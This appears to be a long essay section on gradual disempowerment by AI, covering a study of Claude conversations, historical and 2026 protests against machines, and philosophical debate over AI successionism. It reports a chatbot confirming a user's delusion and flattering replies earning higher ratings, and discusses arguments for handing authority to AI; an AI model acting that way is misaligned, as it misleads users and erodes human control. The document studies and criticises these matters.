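People can also keep their skills and still let a machine make their judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* uses "disempowerment" more narrowly than that paper does. In its sense, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really hers, or acting against her own values.

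The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. They had Claude models rate each conversation and checked a sample of the ratings against human ones. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about being followed. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

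Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Some users asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's text word for word, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had actually acted against their values, and in 0.048% they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

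In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and seemed to regret it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This lends some support to Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer AI systems that flatter them.

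Companies train their chatbots on human preference ratings, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one reason may be a change in who left ratings.

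The low overall rates are reassuring about Claude's effect on most users in a single conversation, but they are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, because the researchers screened out purely technical uses and counted help with low-stakes tasks as harmless. They would probably not have counted an official who let Claude rank the bids for a contract as disempowered, yet gradual disempowerment could consist almost entirely of handovers like this one.

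### From individuals to societies

Most of these studies followed people for minutes or months, and even the programmers' records cover only eight years, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen to whole societies over decades. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that little is known about the effects of using AI every day for a long time, even on individuals. In its study of 51 daily chatbot users, the gains in agency they perceived shaped how they used AI. Boudreaux says that his own agency has grown in many ways, because he can now write apps and build simulations. But a person can gain abilities from AI while the institutions around her become harder for anyone to control.

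Earlier tools also made people lose skills, usually without reducing their control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people can do now that they have satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on it. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars is clearly not disempowering by this standard, because drivers still decide where to go. Relying on a system to decide which roads a country should build might be disempowering if no one left in the transport ministry could tell a good plan from a bad one.

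Societies can also bring a skill back. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s and restored it in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite signals. It could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. A society needs only enough people with a skill to teach it to the rest, but it has to pay them to practise something a machine does more cheaply.

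A society can also lose a skill without any individual losing it. Suppose a country has 10,000 air accident investigators with careers of 40 years, and trains 250 new ones a year to replace those who retire. If it stops training them because AI does the job better, every working investigator might remain as good as ever, and a study like the Polish one would find no deskilling. But half of the investigators would be gone after 20 years, and all of them after 40. The country could easily reverse its decision in the first few years by reopening its training courses, but this would be very hard once the last people who could teach them had retired. The fall in hiring of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI may therefore matter more for whether delegation can be reversed than whether experienced doctors get slightly worse at finding polyps.

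## Whether people do resist: the record up to December 2026

Gradual disempowerment would probably take decades, which leaves people a long time to fight it. Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that theorists of disempowerment have hardly considered that people might resist. The paper examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation and mass surveillance, accumulate until society collapses. Both scenarios contain many feedback loops, but all of them make things worse. A loss of jobs or freedom never provokes a reaction that slows the next loss, so society slides towards catastrophe with little conflict.

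The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that automated security forces could stop a revolt. But that argument covers only why resistance would fail, not who would resist, when, or what companies and governments might concede before the revolt was over.

Jedlička proposes several mechanisms to fill the gap, starting with belief. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever the state of its accounts. Likewise, workers who blame AI for their dismissal may organise against it even if the real cause was a bad management decision. Mobilisation turns such beliefs into organised action, and it usually provokes countermobilisation by people with something to lose. The two sides might be people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost work or independence because of those companies.

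People's psychology could lead them to resist machines or to defend them. According to reactance theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom they value try to get it back, so an old man whose care robot nags him about his diet may come to hate care robots. But people also grow attached to machines. In one study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds with wordless household robots within days, so a generation brought up partly by machines might defend them.

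Countries would also react differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections could soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people say about it. These differences make it less likely that all countries would become dependent on AI together, though a cautious country would still face pressure to keep up with its rivals. Even one country that kept its people employed and skilled could later help the others, as the Merchant Marine Academy could help the navy with celestial navigation.

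These mechanisms lead to what Jedlička calls a social singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI advances explosively. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold, and that is powerful enough to redirect how AI is built, used or governed. It could happen before the technological singularity that people fear, and even prevent it.

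The idea is hard to test. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment might proceed for a long time before a sudden revolt, so years without a revolt don't count against it. A failed revolt might also strengthen the existing order. The paper gives no probabilities and does not specify when one mechanism would outweigh another. It makes a good case that theorists should expect conflict, but a much weaker one that the conflict would change the outcome.

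### Machine-breakers and a power station

The Luddites are the obvious precedent. Between 1811 and 1812, English textile workers broke into workshops at night and smashed machinery in the name of a probably mythical Ned Ludd. In Lancashire they attacked power looms, in Yorkshire frames that did the work of skilled cloth finishers, and in Nottinghamshire old-fashioned knitting frames whose owners used them to make shoddy goods at low rates of pay. The government sent about 12,000 troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the machines stayed in use.

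The Swing Riots of 1830 began in Kent, where farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Threshing by hand had given them work in winter, when farms had little else for them to do. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, and threatening letters from an imaginary "Captain Swing" often preceded them.

In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment to identify the parishes with machines. Riots broke out in about 26% of the parishes with a machine and about 14% of those without. Parishes that bought machines might have been restless for other reasons, so they also looked at soil. Early machines worked best on wheat, which grows well in heavy soil, and parishes with more heavy soil had both more machines and more riots.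 The effect was smaller where labourers could find other work nearby and larger where enclosure had deprived them of common land.

This finding supports Jedlička. If machines could do nearly every job, nobody would have other work nearby, and the comparison between parishes suggests that there would be more unrest than in 1830. But the state's response supports the pessimists. It sentenced 252 people to death, executed 19 of them, and transported about 480 people to Australia as convicts.

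But in *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé called the labourers' campaign by far the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Many farmers had little reason to bring them back, since labour was cheap and farmers paid local taxes to support the unemployed. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the riots also led voters in nearby constituencies to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

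Peaceful opposition stopped nuclear power in Austria. By 1978 the country had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. After years of protest, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum, which he expected to win. About 50.5% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant has never operated.

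Some of the voters who rejected it mainly wanted to get rid of Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Austria could also bear the loss of one power station, because it had rivers and coal to generate electricity and could import more from its neighbours, some of it nuclear. The plant's opponents needed to win only a single vote, whereas an office can replace its staff a few at a time without any public vote.

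### The marches of 2026

London had three notable marches against AI in 2026, and reports disagree about how many people came. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who took part in the first, on 28 February, described "thousands" of marchers, while the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak puts the figure at more than 300. For the 21 November march, organised by the campaign group Pause AI UK, Yeni Şafak reports hundreds and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) gives roughly 1,000. Neither outlet identifies who counted the marchers.

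Hundreds marched again in London on 5 December, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that the organisers, a group called Pull the Plug, had more than 30 partner organisations and described the march as one of the largest yet against AI. Turnout averaged at most a few dozen marchers per partner organisation.

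Protests in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have offices, have not clearly grown. The movement Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people there in March, by its founder's count. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) puts its July march at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* puts it at just over 200. On 14 November the movement held rallies in about 20 cities to urge Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports some 150 people in San Francisco and, by the organiser's count, about 100 in Paris. Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar* reports that a demonstration in Stockholm drew several hundred.

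The most ambitious protest planned was the National Walkout to Freeze AI, on 20 October. Irreplaceable, a group founded in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised rallies for it in 50 American cities and campuses, with partners including National Nurses United, a large union. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens at a state college near New York City. There seems to be no national count. If the 50 sites averaged between 25 and 100 people, the total would be between 1,250 and 5,000.

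These numbers are tiny compared with the number of people who are worried. In an AP-NORC poll published the same month, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The 64% represents roughly 170 million people and includes majorities of both parties. Americans do march in large numbers over other issues. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump said that 5 million people attended in June 2025, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Even if the true figure was half that, the crowd was hundreds of times larger than any plausible total for the walkout.

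The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer met a lawyer in his thirties who helps to explain the gap. He happened to see the February march and asked what it was about. He used AI every day to draft documents, admitted that it sometimes wrote better than he did, and was worried about his job. He was curious and sympathetic, but giving up the software would only have made him slower than other lawyers.

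People can change their minds about joining very quickly, as threshold models of protest predict. Pause AI UK's first demonstration, in 2023, had two people. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quotes the group's director as saying that suddenly "the message clicks". But the news was about extinction and machines out of control, which gave people a sudden danger to react to, and gradual disempowerment might never do that. Even if everyone at the November march was a new recruit, at most one in twenty of those who signed up took part.

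The director compared the group's growth to an exponential curve. Growing from two people to 1,000 in a little over three years takes about nine doublings, or one every four or five months. At that pace, the marches would reach 2.4 million people after another eleven doublings, in about four years. Few movements grow so steadily for so long, and San Francisco's has not. But the calculation shows that small crowds today are poor evidence of how large the crowds will be in 2030.

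### Where opponents have leverage

A march costs an AI company almost nothing. Some opponents can do more, because they control something the company needs.

Data centres need land, water, electricity and usually a permit from a local authority. Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over them in the United States, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents of local data centres in Manchester, Devon and Cardiff joined London's December march. By far the largest protests of 2026 were also over a building site, in the Philippines. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that tens of thousands of people demonstrated there in November against a US-led alliance that plans an AI hub in the country the size of about 3,000 football fields. In Common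 Dreams' *Down With Data Centers*, activists call for a weekend of action in at least 30 countries on 23 and 24 January 2027.

A data centre is a visible target in a fixed place, and its neighbours bear much of the harm, so they have less reason to leave the campaigning to others. But many of them object to noise, water use or electricity bills and would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. A company that loses a planning dispute in one county can usually try another, so local opposition will slow AI as a whole only if suitable sites become scarce.

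Parents have had more success. New York City's schools imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils, and Los Angeles has also restricted it widely. On 3 November, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools in schools unless administrators switched them on. Parents still rallied in seven cities the following week, as Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports, and one mother found that pupils could still reach Google's chatbot on phones and tablets. Campaigners were not the only pressure on Google, which also had to consider school districts' new rules. Resisting AI is easier in schools than in most places, because a state school won't go bankrupt if another school uses more software.

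Unions have won binding limits on automation and AI. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they ratified the following February runs until 2030 and keeps a ban on equipment that works without any human involvement. Clerical and technical workers at Yale University want similar protection. In October 2026, after 14 months of negotiations, they held their largest rally since their union's founding in 1983, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). They accuse Yale of introducing an AI tool without the 90 days' notice that an existing agreement requires.

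Workers inside technology companies are also organising, although Jedlička expects people who depend on AI for their living to defend it. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that records how they use their computers to train AI models. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, mainly to oppose military uses of AI. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, quotes one Meta worker who says that colleagues used to accept the risk of a layoff in return for high pay, until they faced invasive monitoring, disrespectful treatment and having to train questionable AI models. Employers still badly need these workers' skills, but that may soon change.

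The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in the United States in March 2026, is meant to unite such groups. Labour, religious and political organisations from left and right support it. Its first demand is that humans remain in charge, so it addresses gradual disempowerment more directly than a campaign over water or copyright does. But supporting the declaration does not commit a group to strike, and groups that agree on keeping humans in charge may disagree about what to give up for it.

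People who favour light regulation of AI are organising as well. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who share this view, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. This is countermobilisation in Jedlička's sense, and Olson's theory predicts it of a small group with much at stake.

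### How much resistance would be enough

Campaigners often cite a benchmark from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on more than 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the higher estimate of turnout at London's November march.

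| Protest | Reported turnout | Share of national population |
|---|---|---|
| AI, London, 21 November 2026 | hundreds to about 1,000 | at most 0.0015% |
| AI hub, Philippines, November 2026 | tens of thousands | under 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons, New York, June 1982 | about 1 million | 0.4% |
| "No Kings", United States, June 2025 | 5 million (organisers) | 1.5% |
| Iraq war, London, February 2003 | 750,000 (police) to 2 million (organisers) | 1.3% to 3.4% |

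The campaigns Chenoweth studied aimed to bring down a government or win independence for a territory, which is different from changing how every firm in a country works. Few of them drew 3.5% of the population, and most of the successful ones did not. In 2020 Chenoweth described the figure as a rule of thumb and pointed out two campaigns that had passed it and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011. Large crowds also tend to form when the cause is strong and the opponent is weak, so a crowd's size may partly be a sign that the campaign is already winning.

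Smaller crowds have had mixed results. The Iraq march did not stop the war. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* is inspired by the 1982 march for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and says that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" after that march. The two governments never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue about how much the protesters contributed.

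In Chenoweth's account, large peaceful movements succeed partly because soldiers, police and officials have friends and relatives in the crowd and start to refuse orders. Automated police would have no such ties to the protesters, so 3.5% could stop being enough even for the kind of campaign on which the figure is based.

The number of people involved is therefore a poor measure of whether resistance could prevent gradual disempowerment. Resistance would have to change what firms and governments gain by replacing people, and do so for all competitors at once, or the cautious ones would lose business to the rest. The dockworkers' contract does this on a small scale. It covers container ports along the whole Atlantic and Gulf coasts, so no port there can undercut its neighbours by removing its workers. An equivalent for AI would have to cover at least the leading developers and the major economies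 that use their systems. Nothing campaigners had won by December 2026 came close to that scope.

Resistance would also have to happen early, while employers still need the workers. Shipping companies negotiated because they could not unload ships without the dockworkers. A union whose members had all been replaced could still protest at the harbour, but the port would keep operating.

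## Whether a better successor would justify replacing humanity

Some people who expect machines to replace humanity would not want resistance to succeed. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be acceptable or good. Andrew Critch, who imagined the "production web", named the view. In its milder form, people live on while machines decide what happens. In the full version, there may be no people left, and machines are the only beings whose lives can go well or badly. Someone can accept the milder form and reject the full one, since a person willing to let machines make the decisions may still want humanity to survive.

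### Children of the mind

Successionists often describe AI systems as children, as Hans Moravec did. He also called them "ourselves in more potent form", a line that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). In *Robot*, Moravec concluded that humans should give these heirs every advantage and bow out once humans can no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and Turing Award winner, took up the idea in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He said that people should prepare for the succession rather than fear it. He has since given four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no common authority that could decide against it, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

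Even if these claims are true and machines will replace people, it doesn't follow that this would be good. Sutton's approval rests more on the comparison with children. He asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also sees nothing sacred about human DNA, and has said he could accept the end of humanity if people were holding the universe back. The writer David A. Price calls technologists with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

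Comparing machines to our children gives us a fair reason to treat machines kindly if they can suffer, but it does little to justify leaving them everything. Parents don't make a child to sell its services, and few expect the child to take their house while they still live there. Many people also have human children who would also want to inherit.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, demands more of a successor than Sutton does. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He doesn't expect a race between companies to produce such a being by default, and he favours international coordination. A successionist can therefore oppose most of what AI companies are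 doing.

In the best-known argument on the subject, at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human, according to the press report that Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote that Page regarded digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free. By 2026, enough people held similar views that Sigal Samuel reported on them as a movement in Vox. *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism before the movement wins.

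### Shiller's argument

None of these people gives much of an argument that a stranger to the idea could check. The philosopher Derek Shiller does, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
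2. These artificial creatures could have significantly better lives than people do, and sustaining them would take fewer resources.
3. People could make way for them at a comparatively small cost to themselves.
4. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.

Therefore, once people can build such creatures, they should bring about their own extinction and devote the world's resources to their successors.

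Shiller rules out force and mass suicide. Humanity would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. People might keep the right to have children of their own, and might do nothing wrong by declining to be replaced. Shiller claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, and accepts that a reader may find this conclusion absurd and take the argument as proof that one of its assumptions is false.

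### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Shiller mostly assumes that artificial consciousness is possible, but sketches an argument for it in a footnote. Neurons seem to control everything people do. If engineers can copy what neurons do, they can build creatures that act as people do, and there would be considerable pressure to believe that those creatures also feel as people do. People already reason this way about animals.

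The argument is stronger for a machine that copies a brain than for one that only produces similar behaviour. Today's chatbots learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote, so what they say about themselves is weak evidence of whether they feel anything. Commercial pressure makes it weaker still. Kulveit points out that an AI persona that claims to be conscious can win protection and resources from users, while companies often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious.

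Alexander suggests that consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete people will have it. But it may come with only a few of the useful ways to process information, in which case a successor might lack it. Alexander adds that a successor might not consist of separate individuals, since a million copies of one program may be more like a hive than a nation. It might not have music or art either, if people have those only because of quirks in how human brains evolved.

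The best-known description of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines a society full of economic and technological wonders with nobody left to enjoy them, a "Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society, because if conscious experience slows a system down or uses extra power, firms will buy systems without it. Unlike Shiller's designers, who want their creatures to be happy, the owner of Hammer Co. wants to make hammers cheaply.

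Even if the successors' lives would be good enough to make the gamble worthwhile, as a successionist might argue, there is no need to take it soon. If successors could flourish for a million years, spending a century finding out whether machines can feel would use 0.01% of that time, while replacing people with machines that feel nothing would waste all of it. Even someone who accepts the rest of Shiller's argument should therefore want to wait, unless waiting carries some other large risk.

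### Better lives from fewer resources

Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and their happiness was incidental. People grow old and ill, want things they can't have, act against their own interests and are cruel to one another. Shiller assumes designers could leave all this out of a successor.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure give human life its depth. He replies that designers could include as much of both as is good for their creations, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount by chance. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later in life. The second objection is that it would be better to improve human beings than to replace them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because evolution did not make bodies easy to repair, and improved humans would still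 need food and space. The third is that humanity matters because it adds to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

These are reasonable replies about what a designer could do, but they give little reason to expect that designers would do it. People have bred broiler chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Nobody wanted the birds to suffer, but customers wanted cheap meat. An AI system's owner would have a similar reason to put its output before its welfare.

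The argument from resources also has implications that most readers would not want to accept. Suppose an island has 1,000 units of resources. A person needs 10 units and has a life worth 5 points, so the island supports 100 people, for a total of 500 points. A machine needs 1 unit and has a life worth 8 points, so the island could support 1,000 machines, for a total of 8,000 points. If the aim is to get the most points, people should make way for machines, because each person uses resources that could support ten of them. The machines should make way in turn once somebody designs a model that needs half a unit. Shiller says that a stronger thesis, on which people should also clear away all animal life to make room for artificial creatures, is about as plausible as the original.

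If the aim is only that many beings have good lives, 50 people could remain on the island alongside 500 machines. That gives 4,250 points, more than eight times the total for the people alone. Premise 2 therefore supports making room for machines much more clearly than it supports extinction.

### What the last generations would lose

Shiller admits that the last humans might feel anguish and loneliness, but sees no reason why they must, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He borrowed a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile, so nobody dies earlier than before but no one new is born. Scheffler conjectured that many of the living would lose interest in much of what they had cared about, because the point of so many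 activities depends on there being people in the future.

A researcher who hopes to contribute to a cure for cancer in 80 years would have little reason to continue. A teacher or somebody restoring a cathedral might feel much the same. If Scheffler is right, even voluntary extinction would require a very large sacrifice from the living, and Shiller's principle would no longer apply, because it requires only comparatively small sacrifices.

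In Shiller's case, unlike James's, humanity has successors. A mathematician might be content to leave her theorems to machines that care about mathematics, but a cancer researcher's work would be of little use to machines, which don't get cancer. The loss would depend on whether people could see the machines as continuing what they had begun, a psychological question on which nobody has good evidence. It would also depend on how the change came about, since people who had chosen artificial children would presumably find it easier to bear than people who had been unable to afford children.

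### The claims of beings who don't exist

Shiller's defence of his principle starts from one that is harder to deny: it is wrong to leave future generations much worse off for a small gain, whoever those generations turn out to be. Suppose a country burns all its coal, lives well for a century and leaves its descendants a ruined climate. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations none of the people alive would have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off. Most people still think the policy was wrong, which suggests that they accept the starting principle.

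Shiller then argues that it is hard to accept this while denying that people should make small sacrifices to make future generations much better off. A choice that changes who will exist doesn't raise or lower any particular person's well-being. It only selects a happier or less happy population, so a duty not to choose the less happy one looks like a duty to choose the happier one. If people weighed only harms, they would have to reject nearly every important policy, because nearly all of them do some harm to the distant future. Shiller compares the resulting principle with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents using medical technology should select the child they expect to have the best life.

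Other philosophers think well-being matters because it matters to somebody. Johann Frick compares giving someone a good life to keeping a promise. A man who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but he has no reason to make promises just so he can keep them. Similarly, people who create a child have strong reasons to give it a good life, but the good life it would have is no reason to create it. On this view, the 1,000 machines on the island have no claim to exist. If people are going to have a successor anyway, the view may still give them some reason to prefer the happier of two, so it weakens the argument from numbers more than the argument from quality.

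In an essay on the survival of humanity, Frick has also argued that people should sustain humanity because it is valuable in itself, not because its survival would mean more happy lives. Shiller challenges anyone who holds this view to name something valuable in people that designers couldn't reproduce, and thinks that being natural is too arbitrary an answer. But the value may lie in humanity itself rather than in any of its features. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents, for example, wouldn't exchange their daughter for a cleverer girl, and they don't need to name a quality the other girl lacks to justify keeping their own.

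Keeping a few human communities for the sake of diversity would preserve the species, but if much of humanity's value lies in people governing themselves and continuing their own history, it would preserve little of that value. Cohen's principle gives people a reason to keep humanity, but a good enough successor could outweigh that reason, and the principle does not specify how much better the successor would have to be.

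### Siding with one's own kind

Page claimed that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams had already answered this charge in a lecture published after his death as *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought "he's a human being" is a perfectly good reason for helping someone. Racists seldom give "he's white" as their only reason, and usually feel obliged to add something false about other people's intelligence or honesty, which suggests that even they don't find skin colour a sufficient reason.

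Williams also denied that people have to show that they matter from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thought human ethics has to start from the fact that human beings matter to human beings. He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who study humanity and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without it. Some humans might agree with the aliens, and Williams thought the question left to ask them was "Which side are you on?"

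Savulescu complained that Williams underestimates how much a preference for one's species resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is, according to Grau (2016), who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, argues more simply that if somebody can judge from a human point of view that humans matter more, somebody else can judge from the same point of view that they don't. On this argument, Sutton can prefer his machines from a human point of view, without claiming to speak for the universe.

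That objection refutes the idea that only humanity's defenders may argue as humans, but it doesn't show that those defenders are doing anything wrong. Shiller himself allows that people who decline to be replaced may do no wrong. He and Williams therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Williams thinks people may side with humanity and Shiller thinks it would be generous of them not to.

Alexander also imagines a fleet of aliens, but his are coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win, although the aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious. He asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter, and that aliens who would violate them are not as superior as they think. This is a convincing argument against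 replacement by conquest, but it does not apply to a successor that people freely choose.

Dean Ball of OpenAI offered another defence in his Harvard lecture against the "silent consensus". He argued that people built civilisation and are therefore entitled to keep running it, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for giving no account of what is good about human life. Another weakness is that the same argument could justify rule by machines if they did most of the building for the next two centuries.

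### Why the idea may spread whether or not it is true

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mainly about why people might come to believe it. In his account, most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but almost nobody is willing to see themselves as a villain. People also find it sad that machines will outdo them at everything they are proud of, frightening to think about extinction, and uncomfortable to be on the losing side of history. And centuries of experience have taught them that technology generally makes life better.

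These beliefs and feelings conflict, and an idea that relieves the conflict has an advantage over ideas that don't. An engineer who accepts successionism can believe that his work is heroic, that history is on his side and that the future will be good. The idea builds mostly on existing attitudes. Guilt about humanity's treatment of animals and the environment makes human extinction look fairer, and the campaigns against racism provide a model for objecting to "substrate chauvinism", a bias against minds that aren't made of flesh. AI systems can also spread the idea, usually in a softer form, as talk of partnership between humans and machines.

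An explanation like this can't refute successionism, because a belief held for a bad reason may still be true. If a man believes a bridge is safe because he is tired and wants to get home, the way to find out whether it is safe is to inspect it. A reader of Kulveit's essay complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about the fear of AI. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom.

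The explanation does affect how much weight other people's belief should carry. Suppose that 60% of AI developers would favour succession if it were good, and that 60% would also favour it if it were bad, because the belief is comforting either way. An outsider who learns that 60% favour it then learns nothing about whether it is good. Ball's silent consensus would be poor evidence for the same reason. The same problem applies to opposition to replacement. Shiller suspects that people reject replacement because they are attached to their own species, an attachment they would have whether or not replacement was a good idea.

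Kulveit puts his direct objections in an appendix. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that humans are still far less wise than they could become, individually or together, so they should improve before deciding. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable, then treating it as support for whichever succession is about to happen.

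### Replacement that people choose and replacement that nobody chose

The dispute of November 2026 was mostly about giving machines authority, the milder form of succession. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people can, it becomes irrational or even unethical not to let it. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

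Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always said that it decides faster and better than democracy. He argues that even if they were right, people should not give up self-government for efficiency. He distinguishes government by AI from letting an AI system drive a car or design a cancer drug, which he often favours.

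His comparison answers the argument from competence well. A wise king might run a country better than its voters do, but that alone doesn't entitle him to the throne. The distinction between governing and doing tasks is harder to defend, because gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through people handing over tasks.

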